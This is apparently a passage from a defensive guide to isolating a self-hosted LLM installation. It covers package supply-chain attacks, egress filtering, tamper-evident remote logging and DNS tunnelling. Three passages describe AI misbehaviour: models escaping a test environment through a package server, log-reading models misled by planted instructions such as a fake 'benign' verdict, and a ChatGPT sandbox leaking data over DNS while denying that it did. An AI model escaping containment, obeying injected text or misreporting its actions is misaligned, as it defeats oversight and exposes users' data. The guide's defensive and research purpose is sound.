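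The test server would have had a good chance of catching the malicious code in both cases if the tester started the gateway. The code in 1.82.7 ran only when the gateway's main module loaded, so a test that stopped after installation would have missed it. The code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. It also had a bug that made it launch copies of itself until the machine crashed, which is how people discovered it, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. The October code also ran whenever Python started and repeated its theft every hour, so its connection attempts would have appeared repeatedly in the log.

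Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the attacker from getting the gateway's keys, even though the malware would still have reached the gateway. Without that block, an administrator who noticed the problem the next morning would have been too late, because according to Martin, the first attempts to use the stolen Amazon logins came within about four and a half hours of the upload.

Model servers have had the same trouble. *TeamPCP strikes again* (Satou, 2026) reports that attackers published three malicious versions of Xinference, a program for serving models, in April 2026, and that its maintainers withdrew them after users noticed odd behaviour. OSV's *MAL-2026-3000* (2026) traces the break-in to a proposed code change that stole secrets from the project's build system. The malware ran when a program loaded Xinference, so in this case it would have started on the model server, where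 everyone's prompts are processed.

### SolarWinds and outbound connections

In 2020 a malicious update went undetected for far longer. Attackers got into the build process for Orion, SolarWinds' network management program, and added a backdoor to updates that SolarWinds then signed and distributed from March. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before it contacted the attackers, and nobody disclosed it until December. A seven-day hold would not have stopped it, and a short test would probably have found nothing.

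Senator Ron Wyden asked in 2021 whether a firewall that blocked outbound connections from Orion servers to the internet could have neutralised the malware. CISA (2021) agreed that it would have, and said it had seen victims with such a firewall where the connection attempts failed and nothing further happened. In the same letter, CISA estimated that nearly 18,000 organisations were potentially exposed, though the attackers broke into far fewer.

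CISA also cautioned that blocking doesn't stop every type of intrusion and that some agencies may need the connections. The second point matters less for a model server, which can do all its work without the internet, but it does apply to the mirror, which has to download files.

### Filtering by address, by name and by content

The mirror may connect only to the office's web proxy, which limits the sites the mirror can reach. An organisation can define those limits by address, name or request.

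| Method | What the filter checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By address | The destination's IP address and port | One address can serve thousands of unrelated sites, and addresses change |
| By name | The site's name, such as `pypi.org` | The filter can't see which file the mirror requests or what it sends |
| Inspecting proxy | The decrypted request, including its method, path and contents | The proxy holds a key that can imitate any site to the mirror |

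Filtering by address is the simplest method, because an ordinary firewall can do it. But PyPI and Debian both deliver files through Fastly, a content delivery network that copies its customers' files to servers around the world. The addresses that serve PyPI also serve many other Fastly customers, so a firewall rule that allows those addresses could also allow traffic to an attacker who signs up with Fastly.

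The example filters by name. On Squid, a common web proxy, these lines go before the rules for the rest of the office:

```
acl mirror    src 10.20.50.10
acl approved  dstdomain deb.debian.org pypi.org files.pythonhosted.org
acl approved  dstdomain github.com .githubusercontent.com
acl approved  dstdomain huggingface.co .hf.co
http_access allow mirror approved
http_access deny mirror
```

When the mirror connects to an encrypted site, it gives the proxy the site's name and then exchanges encrypted data that the proxy can't read. On a shared content network, the encrypted request may be for a different customer's site. Some networks now block such mismatched requests, but the proxy can't check whether a given network does.

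An inspecting proxy decrypts each connection, examines the request and re-encrypts it for the real site. It can permit only the GET method, which blocks ordinary uploads, and only certain paths, such as `/openai/` on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The mirror has to trust a certificate authority that the proxy controls, so anyone who takes over the proxy can send the mirror false files, though the signatures and hashes would catch some of them.

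Sites that accept uploads from anyone weaken all three methods. The example needs GitHub for llama.cpp and Hugging Face for weights, and an attacker can open an account on either. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository became the top trending model on Hugging Face and spread a program that stole passwords, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). A filter that permits Hugging Face by address or name would have let it through. A path filter would have blocked it, but can't block a malicious file in the real publisher's folder. Large files also complicate path filtering, because Hugging Face delivers them from separate storage sites under paths that don't name the publisher.

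Malware can also use these sites to communicate. The October version of LiteLLM read the address of its control server from a file on GitHub every hour. If an organisation let its gateway reach GitHub, the malware would have found that address, and only a filter that blocked the control server itself would have stopped it from connecting. An attacker could also store stolen data in a GitHub account, even through a GET request if the path contains the data.

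Filtering by name is probably enough for the mirror, because the mirror doesn't run the code it downloads. The same filtering would be much weaker protection for a gateway or a tool machine.

### The mirror as a target

Attacks on Microsoft's update server show that a compromised mirror is a real danger. Like the example's Linux mirror, Windows Server Update Services (WSUS) downloads updates once and distributes them to a whole network. In October 2025 attackers began exploiting CVE-2025-59287, a flaw that let anyone who could reach a WSUS server run code on it with full system rights, without logging in. MS-ISAC's *A Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Server Update Services (WSUS)* (2025) warned that an attacker could then send malicious updates to the server's clients.

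The first attacks hit servers that were open to the internet on WSUS's usual ports, 8530 and 8531, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Actively Exploited WSUS Bug Added to CISA KEV List*. An update server doesn't need to accept connections from the internet. In the example, only five zones can contact the mirror, but one of them contains the tool machine.

OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models got out of a test environment in July 2026 through an internal package server that could reach the internet.

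OpenAI announced new network protections for its research systems in a technical report published in August. It is restricting outbound traffic to a small set of approved destinations and closing indirect routes through shared services and private links. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, directly or through another machine, and can use only a service that holds cached copies. Other research workloads need individual permission for live downloads. Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls keep workloads from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI is also adding alarms for intrusions, data theft and unusual traffic volumes.

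OpenAI now requires untrusted code written by models to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these machines can still reach. OpenAI has announced these measures, but some were still in progress in August, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI thinks went wrong than of what works.

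The example has an indirect route of the same kind, since the tool machine can contact the mirror and the mirror can contact the web proxy. Several changes make it safer:

- **The mirror's web server offers only files already on its disk.** A separate program downloads new files on a schedule, from a list that only administrators can edit. No request from another zone can start a download.
- **Neither program can change the approved files.** The web server has read-only access to them. The download program can write only to the quarantine folder, which the web server shows to the test server alone.
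- **The mirror holds no signing key.** An intruder there can delete files or hold back updates, but can't approve a new one.

An organisation with more to protect can move the mirror's downloads to a separate "fetcher" VM in its own zone. The fetcher downloads files through the proxy and delivers them to the mirror by SFTP (file transfer over SSH). The mirror then has no outbound connection, and the fetcher accepts no connections from it, so an intruder who reaches the mirror from the tool machine has no permitted route to the internet. This setup requires one more small VM and two more firewall rules.

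Blocking the tool machine's access to the mirror is even simpler. The host already starts a clean copy of that VM for every task, so administrators can install the approved packages in its disk image beforehand. Scripts that need a package missing from the image will fail, and employees will have to ask for it.

### Waiting periods and urgent patches

The WSUS flaw also shows the risk of a fixed waiting period. Microsoft's patch of 14 October 2025 did not fully fix the flaw, according to CISA's *Microsoft Releases Out-of-Band Security Update to Mitigate CVE-2025-59287* (2025). Microsoft released an emergency patch on 23 October, and Sophos saw attackers using the flaw the next day (*Windows Server Update Services (WSUS) vulnerability abused to harvest sensitive data*). An organisation that held the emergency patch for seven days would have installed it on 30 October, six days after Sophos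 saw those attacks.

The argument for waiting is that most malicious releases of popular packages disappear quickly. Both LiteLLM attacks ended within three hours. PyPI gives three days as an example of a delay. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reviewed support for such delays in March, and by April both of Python's main installers, pip and uv, could apply one with a single setting. Since July 2026, PyPI has also rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, so an attacker with stolen credentials can't get around the delay by adding malware to an older version that everyone considers safe.

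Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a waiting period works only because other people install the release first and get hacked. The March attack on LiteLLM partly supports this, since users found the malware and sent PyPI 13 reports. But security companies also scan new packages without waiting for victims. An organisation that wants to help find malware can copy releases on the first day and run them on its sealed test server during the wait. It then has to check that PyPI still offers a release before approving it, because the mirror keeps its copy after PyPI withdraws the original.

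Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* points out that malware can be written to outlast any delay, and that developers will look for ways around a rule that slows everything down. Sonatype sells an alternative, but SolarWinds proves the point about malware. A waiting period is still worth having because it takes almost no money or effort and would have stopped all the package attacks described here except SolarWinds.

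The delay should depend on the type of file:

| File | Normal delay | Urgent security fix |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's security updates | None after the test | Same day |
| Python packages and llama.cpp | Seven days | Same day, if a second administrator agrees |
| Model weights | Fourteen days | Rarely needed |

Debian's developers prepare its security updates, so somebody besides the original author has already handled them. An exception to the delay for Python packages should require a published security advisory that names the flaw and the fixed version. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the delay by calling a malicious release a security fix. The hash check and the test server still apply, but the test can take an hour.

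Segmentation gives administrators more time to decide on some updates. In the example network, a llama.cpp flaw that an attacker can exploit only through port 8080 is less urgent than on an open network, because the attacker must first control the harness. A flaw in the harness's web page is urgent because every office laptop can reach the page. A flaw that a malicious document can trigger is also urgent, because the firewall lets documents through.

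### Carrying files in by hand

An organisation could disconnect the mirror from the internet and bring files in on a portable drive. The 63 GB of weights fit on a cheap drive and take about ten minutes to copy at 100 megabytes per second. No zone would then have a permitted route to the internet, which would remove the problems with filters and shared content networks.

The files still need the same checks, because a malicious package is just as dangerous when it arrives on a drive. The drive adds another risk, because somebody has to plug it into an office computer and then into a machine inside the protected network. Malware such as Stuxnet has crossed into isolated networks this way. A drive can also carry data out. Write-once discs avoid this, though the weights would need several.

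The bigger drawback of carrying files by hand is delay. Somebody has to collect the updates, check them and walk to the server room every week, and an urgent patch waits until that person is at work. People tend to skip such chores. In the example, the filtered mirror is probably safer in practice because the updates actually arrive. Hand-carrying makes more sense for an installation that handles state secrets, or for weights alone, which change a few times a year.

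## Logs and monitoring on a separate host

Something harmful may get past even careful update checks, and administrators then need logs to find out what it did. Logs on the affected machine are of little use, because an intruder with root access can edit or delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warned in 2024 guidance on event logging that attackers do this to avoid detection, and advised keeping logs on a separate or segmented network. In the example, the log host is a separate small computer, so an intruder who escapes from a VM to either server still can't reach the log host's disk.

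### What survives a break-in

Suppose an attacker breaks into llama.cpp at 14:00 and becomes root on the model server at 14:05. Between those times, the attacker can falsify llama.cpp's own messages, but not those from nginx or the kernel. From 14:05, the attacker can falsify everything the model server sends, using the server's real certificate. The log host still has the messages it received before then, perhaps including a record of the request that caused the break-in.

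*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes the same limit for a system that records the actions of AI agents. The system can protect entries written before a compromise, but it can't guarantee that later ones are true. The paper takes this limit from Schneier and Kelsey, who worked out in the late 1990s how to protect logs on a machine that an attacker may capture.

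Records from other machines help with the period after 14:05. The firewall logs every connection it refuses from the model server, and the harness logs every request it sends. If the model server's log shows 12 requests for an hour in which the harness sent 15, something is wrong with either the server or the harness.

A fast attacker may also change records before they leave the machine. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that ordinary logging programs queue records briefly, so an attacker who gains root quickly enough has a chance to alter them. Their system, Nitro, computes a cryptographic tag in the kernel as each event happens and then replaces the key, so an intruder who becomes root a moment later can't forge the tag. Nitro lost almost no records under heavy load, while other systems lost 31–98%. All these systems log individual system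 calls, which is far more detail than the example needs. For six zones, sending each record immediately is probably enough.

### From nginx to the log host's disk

Each machine runs rsyslog, a common Linux program that collects log records and forwards them. One record travels like this:

1. The model server finishes a reply, and nginx writes a line with the time, the caller's address, the route, the status code and the duration. The line contains no text from the prompt.
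2. nginx passes the line to rsyslog on the same machine, which puts it in a queue.
3. rsyslog sends it, encrypted, to port 6514 on 10.20.40.10. The firewall lets the packet through as part of an open connection.
4. rsyslog on the log host adds the time of arrival and writes the line to a file named after the sender's address. It then sends an acknowledgement.
5. The model server's rsyslog removes the line from its queue.

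The log server should name each file after the IP address the connection comes from, which rsyslog calls `fromhost-ip`. Each log message also contains a host name, but the sender can set it to anything. If the file name came from that host name, an intruder on the tool machine could add lines to the bastion's file.

This configuration on the model server does the sending:

```
module(load="omrelp")

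action(type="omrelp" target="10.20.40.10" port="6514"
       tls="on" tls.caCert="/etc/rsyslog/ca.crt"
       tls.myCert="/etc/rsyslog/model.crt"
       tls.myPrivKey="/etc/rsyslog/model.key"
       tls.authMode="name" tls.permittedPeer=["loghost"]
       queue.type="LinkedList" queue.filename="to-loghost"
       queue.maxDiskSpace="10g" queue.saveOnShutdown="on"
       action.resumeRetryCount="-1")
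```

The name `loghost` only has to match the log host's certificate, so it doesn't need to resolve to an address. The last three lines make rsyslog keep up to 10 GB of unsent records on disk and retry forever.

### Outages and one-way links

If each machine produces a one-kilobyte record every second, 10 GB holds almost four months of records. A queue can still fill up, for instance during an attack that generates millions of records. Then either the program that writes the records has to wait or rsyslog discards some of them, which rsyslog's *How reliable should reliable logging be?* calls a policy choice. rsyslog can discard the least serious records first. In the example, losing the model server's health figures is acceptable. The harness should stop making tool calls when it can't record them, although this lets an attacker who fills the queue interrupt the service.

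The model server stores its log records locally until it can send them to the log host. An attacker who first disables the log host can then break into the model server and delete the unsent records, so administrators should treat an outage of the log host as a possible attack.

The example sends its records by RELP, a protocol made for reliable logging. The alternatives are UDP and plain TCP.

| Protocol | Can the sender detect an outage? | What can go missing |
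|---|---|---|
| UDP | No | Everything sent during the outage, and any packet lost on the way |
| TCP | Yes, after a delay | Records in transit when the connection breaks |
| RELP | Yes | Nothing in transit, but a few records may arrive twice |

TCP acknowledgements come from the receiving machine's kernel, so they don't show that rsyslog there has read the data. With RELP, the receiving program sends the acknowledgement, which is why the rsyslog project recommends RELP for full reliability. The record may still be in the log host's memory when the program acknowledges it, so a power cut could destroy it.

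Some high-security networks send logs over a data diode, a device that physically carries data in only one direction. Often it is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An intruder on the log host can't send anything back through it, including malicious replies to the programs that forward the logs. But acknowledgements can't come back either, which rules out ordinary TCP and RELP. If the log host goes down, the sender can't tell and keeps sending, so its disk queue doesn't save those records. Numbering the records shows the log host which ones are missing, and sending each one several times makes gaps rarer, but neither prevents losses during a long outage. A diode seems excessive for the example, where the firewall already stops the log host from starting connections to any zone but the mirror's.

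### Pushing records or pulling metrics

Administrators also want metrics, which are regular measurements such as requests per minute or free graphics memory. Many monitoring systems pull metrics from each machine. Prometheus, for example, connects to a port on every machine, typically every 15 to 60 seconds, and reads the current figures. In a push system, each machine opens a connection to the monitor and sends its figures.

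| | Push | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| New firewall rules in the example | None, because port 6514 is already open | From the log zone to each of the other five zones |
| Ports that accept connections | One, on the log host | One on every monitored machine |
| An intruder on the monitor can start connections to | The mirror | Every monitored machine |
| When a machine stops working | Its records stop, and an alarm has to watch for that | The next request fails |

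Pull makes the monitor one of the best-connected machines in the installation, second only to the bastion. Push suits the example better. llama.cpp can report its metrics if the administrator starts it with `--metrics`, and a timer on the model server can run this command every minute:

```
curl -s --unix-socket /run/llama-cpp/llama-cpp.sock \
  http://localhost/metrics | grep -v '^#' | logger -t llama-metrics
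```

The figures are then sent as ordinary log records, and nginx's list of permitted routes does not change. The log host also uses them as a heartbeat and raises an alarm if none arrive for three minutes.

The log host isn't allowed to contact the office, so it is better to pull alarms from it. One of the two administrators' computers can log in through the bastion every five minutes with a key that permits only one command, which prints the current alarms. If the log host doesn't answer, the computer treats that as an alarm too. This requires no new firewall rule, but it only works while the administrator's computer is on.

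### Append-only files and hash chains

The bastion can reach port 22 on the log host, so an attacker with an administrator's login might delete the evidence there. Daily work only requires an account that can read the logs but not change them, and administrators can do anything that requires root at the machine's keyboard. If SSH logins are limited to the read-only account, the attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the log host to delete the logs.

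Append-only storage lets users add data but not change what is already there. On Linux, `chattr +a` makes a file append-only, but root can undo this with `chattr -a`. Write-once discs are more dependable, and a 25 GB disc holds about nine months of records if the whole installation produces a kilobyte a second. Some storage systems can also lock files for a fixed period, during which even administrators can't delete them.

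A hash chain doesn't prevent changes, but it reveals them. The log host computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

`h(i) = H(h(i−1) || m(i))`

Here `m(i)` is entry number i, `||` joins two pieces of data end to end, and `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, so each hash depends on every earlier entry.

SHA-256 is too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry and keeps the last four digits. The chain starts from 0. The entries are the destination ports of three connections that the model server tried to make. The second is an attempt to log in to the harness by SSH.

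| Entry | Port | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6514 | 31 × 0 + 6,514 = 6,514 | 6514 |
| 2 | 22 | 31 × 6,514 + 22 = 201,956 | 1956 |
| 3 | 443 | 31 × 1,956 + 443 = 61,079 | 1079 |

An intruder on the log host changes the 22 to 443 to make the attempt look like a download from the mirror. An administrator who recalculates the second hash then gets 2377 instead of the recorded 1956 and can see that the entry was edited. If the intruder also replaces that hash, the third one no longer matches, because 31 × 2,377 + 443 = 74,130, which gives 4130 instead of 1079.

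A thorough intruder recalculates all of them. The file then contains 6514, 2377 and 4130, and every check succeeds. Deleting the last entry with its hash also leaves a valid chain. Only someone who wrote down 1079 somewhere else can tell that anything happened. (With the toy function, the intruder could even get 1079 back by changing the third entry to 7392. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such an entry.)

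Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a chain of this kind for an AI agent's permissions, with a function that returns the latest hash so operators can store it elsewhere. That location should have a different owner or at least different passwords. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the same operator still requires people to trust that operator. In the example, an administrator can print the hash every evening and put the page in a drawer. An intruder can still rewrite any entries added since the last printout, so on a busier system the hash should be copied every hour.

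Bindschaedler and colleagues put such hashes on a public blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events. They recommend this for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper. They consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit.

### What to record

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, part of its reference architecture for confidential VMs, says operators need to know about health, capacity, failures and attestation, but don't need prompts, replies, weights or keys. Text logging should be off by default. The VM reports throughput, latency, GPU use and errors. Key-release decisions go to the security team's monitoring system with the time, the software version and the reason for any failure.

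Logs that omit the text of prompts and responses are enough to find out why a server is slow, but not to investigate a prompt injection. An investigator has to know which document contained the instruction and what the model did after reading it, and without the text, the records of a successful attack look like those of any other task.

Bindschaedler and colleagues offer something in between. For each action they record:

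- what the model proposed and which rules the harness checked
- who approved the action, if anyone
- what ran, and what it changed
- hashes of the documents that the model had read
- the versions of the software involved
- which other agent, if any, asked for the action

The records leave out the model's reasoning. Each event's text is encrypted separately with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events gets only three keys. Recording took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. In one test, on decisions by safety rules, a search using the records' structure returned only relevant events, while about one in 77 results of a plain text search was relevant. The test used synthetic data, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

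The example can use a simpler version:

| Source | What goes to the log host |
|---|---|
| Firewall | Refused connections and changes to the rules |
| Model server | Time, route, status, number of tokens, duration, health figures |
| Harness | User, conversation number, tool, decision, approver, hashes of uploaded files and tool calls |
| Mirror | Each file it delivered, the file's hash and who requested it |
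| Bastion and hypervisors | Logins, and VMs started, stopped or changed |

The conversations stay on the harness, which already stores them, and the log host keeps hashes that show whether anyone has altered them. But an intruder on the harness could delete a poisoned document, and the hash would then show only that something is missing.

An organisation that wants to keep such evidence can have the harness encrypt a copy of each conversation with a public key and send it to the log host. The private key stays on a hardware token in a safe, so an intruder on the log host can't read the copies. The copies need their own upload port and firewall rule, because a long conversation is far larger than rsyslog's default limit of 8 kilobytes per message. This seems worth the trouble if the harness can do real damage, but probably not if it only does low-risk work such as adding up spreadsheets.

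Copies also have to be deleted on time, after 30 days under a rule like Bonn's. Deleting entries would break a hash chain, so Kodathala calculates the chain from a hash of the text instead of the text itself. The system can then erase the text, and the chain can still be verified. However, anyone who guesses a short message can confirm the guess by hashing it. Adding a random number to each message before hashing, and erasing that number with the text, prevents this.

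### Prompt stores as targets

In January 2025, Wiz researchers took a few minutes to find a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held over a million log entries, including chat histories and API keys in plain text. Vyro AI, which makes several AI apps, left a server with 116 GB of user logs open in the same way, according to Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025).

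A firewall would have kept strangers out of both databases. But an intruder already on the network also looks for databases like these, because one login gives access to everyone's conversations.

Developers of harnesses often want a store like this. Langfuse is a popular open-source program that records traces, which show every model call and tool call behind an answer, usually with the full text. It keeps them in ClickHouse, the same software DeepSeek used for the database it left open. Langfuse's *Networking* states that only the web server has to be reachable and that Langfuse works without internet access, although its check for new versions then fails. The page also describes the web server as safe to expose publicly.

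Two flaws from 2026 are a reason to keep the trace server on a separate host. *Traces of RCE* (Silaghi, 2026) reports that anyone with a key for sending traces to one project could make later traces from other projects readable without a login and, in some circumstances, run code on the server. Version 3.168.0 fixed this flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41487 Detail*, the other flaw let an ordinary project member send a stored key for a commercial model to a server of their choice.

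Both attacks require a valid account or key. The harness has such a key, so an intruder there could have used the first one. If the example adds Langfuse, it should go in its own zone, such as 10.20.100.0/24 on VLAN 100:

| May start a connection | To | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Langfuse | TCP 443 |
| Langfuse | Logs | TCP 6514 |
| Langfuse | Mirror | TCP 443 |
| Administration | Langfuse | TCP 22 |

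Developers can open Langfuse's web page through an SSH tunnel from the bastion. Langfuse shouldn't run on the log host, because a flaw in a large web application would then endanger the evidence stored there. It also shouldn't hold keys for any model. An organisation with a few dozen users could turn Langfuse on only for test conversations, which avoids most of the problem.

### Flaws in the logging software

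Logging software reads text that attackers write, so a flaw in it can give them access to the machine that runs it. The best-known case is Log4Shell, from December 2021. Log4j, a logging library used in very many Java programs, treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch something from another server. An attacker could put such text in a login field, and the program that logged it would download the attacker's code and run it. The text could pass through several machines before it was logged, so servers that no outsider could contact directly were vulnerable too. Blocking outbound connections stopped the usual form of the attack.

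Fluent Bit, a program that collects and forwards logs, had five serious flaws that became public in November 2025. Katz (2025), in *Critical Vulnerabilities in FluentBit Expose Cloud Environments to Remote Takeover*, describes them for Oligo. Two are especially relevant to a log host:

- **CVE-2025-12972:** Fluent Bit could name its output files after a label in the incoming record. An attacker who controlled the label could write files elsewhere on the disk, and in many setups this led to running code. Katz writes that the flaw left some systems vulnerable for over eight years.
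- **CVE-2025-12969:** An administrator who set up user names and passwords, but no shared key, got no authentication at all. Anyone who could reach the port could send false records.

Attackers could use the flaws in Fluent Bit to erase records of their activity or hide a real alarm among thousands of false ones. Katz lists 4.1.1 and 4.0.12 as the fixed versions, but *Fluent Bit contains five vulnerabilities* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025) lists 4.2.0, so 4.2.0 or later is the safe choice. According to CERT, attackers need network access to Fluent Bit to exploit many of the flaws.

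In the example, five zones have that kind of access to the log host, but the tool machine doesn't need it. The harness already records each command and its output, and the second server's hypervisor records when the VM starts and stops. Removing `"tools"` from the firewall's logging rule would lose almost no useful information, because an intruder on the tool machine could falsify its records anyway.

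An intruder who takes over the log host can read the records and try to attack the mirror. The intruder can also send malformed acknowledgements over the other machines' open connections, hoping to exploit a flaw in their copies of rsyslog. Running rsyslog without root privileges limits what the intruder can do through such a flaw.

### AI models that read logs

A security team may want a language model to summarise the logs. But the logs can include file names, web addresses and user names from login attempts, and an attacker can put instructions in any of these, which makes the log another route for prompt injection.

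Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added such instructions to records of attacks and gave them to the model gpt-4o-mini. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions almost never worked. A fake end to the log followed by a verdict of "benign" misled the model in 96% of summaries, usually by making it omit or downplay the attack. When they restricted the model to fixed answers, the figure was still 38%.

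That model is old, and newer ones vary a lot. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for running commands and logs with commands planted in them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. Telling the models only to investigate stopped most of them, but Llama still ran the commands 30% of the time. Security filters from Microsoft and Google caught at most one of the 32 attacks, though they recognised the same instructions outside a log.

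Shah first recommends limiting such a model to read-only tools. In the example, it needs no tools, because an administrator can export a day's records and ask it for a summary. The fixed alarms should work without the model, and its output alone shouldn't be enough to close an alarm. Like a model that reviews tool calls, it should run on a different machine from the model server.

### Usage reports to software makers

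Some serving software also sends records to its maker, and vLLM does so by default. The example report in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* contains a random ID, the cloud provider, the types and number of processors, the amount of memory, the type of model and about a dozen settings, but no prompts. vLLM's developers use the data to decide which hardware and models to work on, and they say none of it is sensitive. That is true for most organisations, although some would rather not disclose their hardware.

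If the example switched to vLLM, one line in the systemd service would turn the reports off:

```
Environment=VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1
```

Setting `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` or creating an empty file at `~/.config/vllm/do_not_track` does the same. vLLM also keeps a copy of its reports in `~/.config/vllm/usage_stats.json`, where an administrator can read them.

The firewall should block the reports anyway, as it already does in the example. Somebody may start vLLM by hand for a test and forget the variable, and an update may add new data to the reports. Every program also has its own switch, and some switches turn off only part of the reporting. With `--usage-stats=no-stack`, Hugging Face's text-generation server leaves out error details but still reports each start and stop, according to the company's *Collection of Usage Statistics*.

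## Running without DNS or a directory service

The firewall can block a program's usage reports because each report needs a connection to an outside server. DNS lookups are harder to contain, because an office's name server forwards them to the internet for any machine that can reach it. The example installation therefore uses no DNS in its six zones. It also does not use the office's directory service, because anyone who controlled the directory could otherwise log in to the model server as an administrator. Both choices make administration somewhat less convenient.

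### How a lookup leaves an isolated network

DNS has no central list of names. As Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026), in *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, explain, a server called a recursive resolver collects each answer step by step on behalf of other machines. Suppose the model server could use the office's resolver and needed the address of `www.example.org`:

1. The model server sends the name to the office resolver.
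2. The resolver checks its cache of recent answers. If the name is there, it replies at once.
3. Otherwise it contacts a root server, which returns the addresses of the name servers for `.org`.
4. A `.org` server returns the address of the name server for `example.org`, which the domain's owner controls.
5. The resolver sends the full name to that server and passes the answer back to the model server.

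The owner of a domain can see every new name that anyone looks up under it. An intruder on the model server can register a domain, add a piece of a stolen prompt to the front of it and look up the result. Nobody has looked up that name before, so the office resolver has no cached answer and sends the query to the intruder's name server. The reply can carry a command back. The model server exchanges packets only with a machine inside the organisation, so a firewall rule against internet connections doesn't stop this.

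This is called DNS tunnelling, and attackers have used it for years. *A Study of Newly Observed Hostnames and DNS Tunneling in the Wild* (Tatang, Quinkert and colleagues, 2019) examined two billion names that first appeared in the summer of 2017. It found 273 domains that had probably been used for tunnels, ten of which belonged to two known espionage groups. One group's domain was still active long after security companies had written about it. Tunnels also have uses other than attacks. *Domainator* (2025) describes Iodine, a free tool used mainly to get internet access on networks that block everything except DNS.

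### How much fits in a name

*Domain Names* (Mockapetris, 1987), the standard that defined DNS messages, limits a name to 255 bytes, or 253 characters as written, and each dot-separated part to 63 characters. Names use letters, digits and hyphens, and ignore case. That gives 37 different characters, enough to store five bits in each, since five bits have 32 possible values.

The intruder's domain, the dots and a counter to keep the pieces in order take up about 23 characters in each query. The other 230 characters carry 5 bits each, for a total of 1,150 bits, or about 144 bytes. At 50 queries a second, that is 7.2 kB a second.

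| Stolen data | Queries | At 50 a second | At one every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password or access key | 1 | At once | At once |
| A 30 kB document | 209 | 4 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 10 MB of prompts | 69,445 | 23 minutes | 8 days |
| The 59 GiB of weights | 440 million | 102 days | 139 years |

DNS is therefore a practical way to steal users' prompts, but a poor way to steal the model itself. Fifty queries a second is a modest assumption. *Forward to Hell?* (2025) found about 17,000 public resolvers with no measurable limit on how fast they answered, although an office's resolver may be stricter.

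An organisation can also watch for tunnels. Rose and colleagues list the usual signs: an unusually large number of queries from one machine, changing patterns, random-looking names, and domains already known to be malicious. Transfers at the speeds in the table's fast column would probably set off an alarm. Those in the slow column might not, and *Real-time Threat Detection Strategies for Resource-constrained Devices* (2024) notes that attackers spread small amounts of data over time to avoid detection. A resolver that blocks known malicious domains can also miss a tunnel, because a newly registered domain may not be on its list.

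NIST's DNS guide also recommends blocking outbound DNS except from approved name servers. This stops malware from using an outside resolver directly, but it doesn't stop the tunnel described above, which goes through an approved server. If a model server doesn't need to look up outside names, removing its access to the resolver is simpler and more reliable than inspecting its queries.

### Isolated code tools that could still look up names

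Large AI companies have overlooked the risk of data leaking through DNS lookups. ChatGPT can run Python code on a user's files inside a container where direct internet connections fail, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the container could still look up names. One malicious prompt, which a user might copy from a website that promised better results, could cause text from every later message in the conversation to leak.

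For a demonstration, Check Point built a customised ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. When a user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, the patient's name and the model's assessment reached the researchers' server. The user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT said it hadn't. No approval request appeared because the model treated the container as unable to send data out. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

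Amazon took longer to fix a similar problem in the "Sandbox" mode of its AgentCore Code Interpreter, which it had advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), the security company reported the leak in September 2025. Amazon deployed a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and Amazon closed the leak in April.

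Amazon said that code in the sandbox needed DNS to find the company's storage service. That is an ordinary reason to leave lookups on, and an administrator of a small installation could easily do the same so that machines can find a mirror or a log host. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* reports a gap in Anthropic's code sandbox too, where the lookup happened before the proxy applied its restrictions.

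The example's only proxy is Squid, which the mirror uses. Squid compares each requested name with the list of approved sites before looking it up, so an intruder on the mirror can't use Squid to send out queries for made-up names. A small gap remains when a request contains a numeric address instead of a name, because Squid then looks up the name that belongs to the address, and that query can go to a name server the address's owner controls. Writing `dstdomain -n` in the list of approved sites turns these lookups off.

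Some software also runs a DNS resolver by default. Many ready-made firewalls run one for the networks behind them, and the Linux VM manager libvirt runs one for guests on its standard virtual network. In 2024, Docker fixed a flaw (CVE-2024-29018) that let containers on a network marked "internal" look up outside names. In the example, the VMs connect to plain bridges, and the firewall drops packets sent to its own port 53.

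An administrator can test for all of these by looking up a random name under a domain the organisation owns, once from every zone, and then checking the query log of that domain's name server. An error message on the machine does not prove that the query was blocked, because the query may have left before the error appeared.

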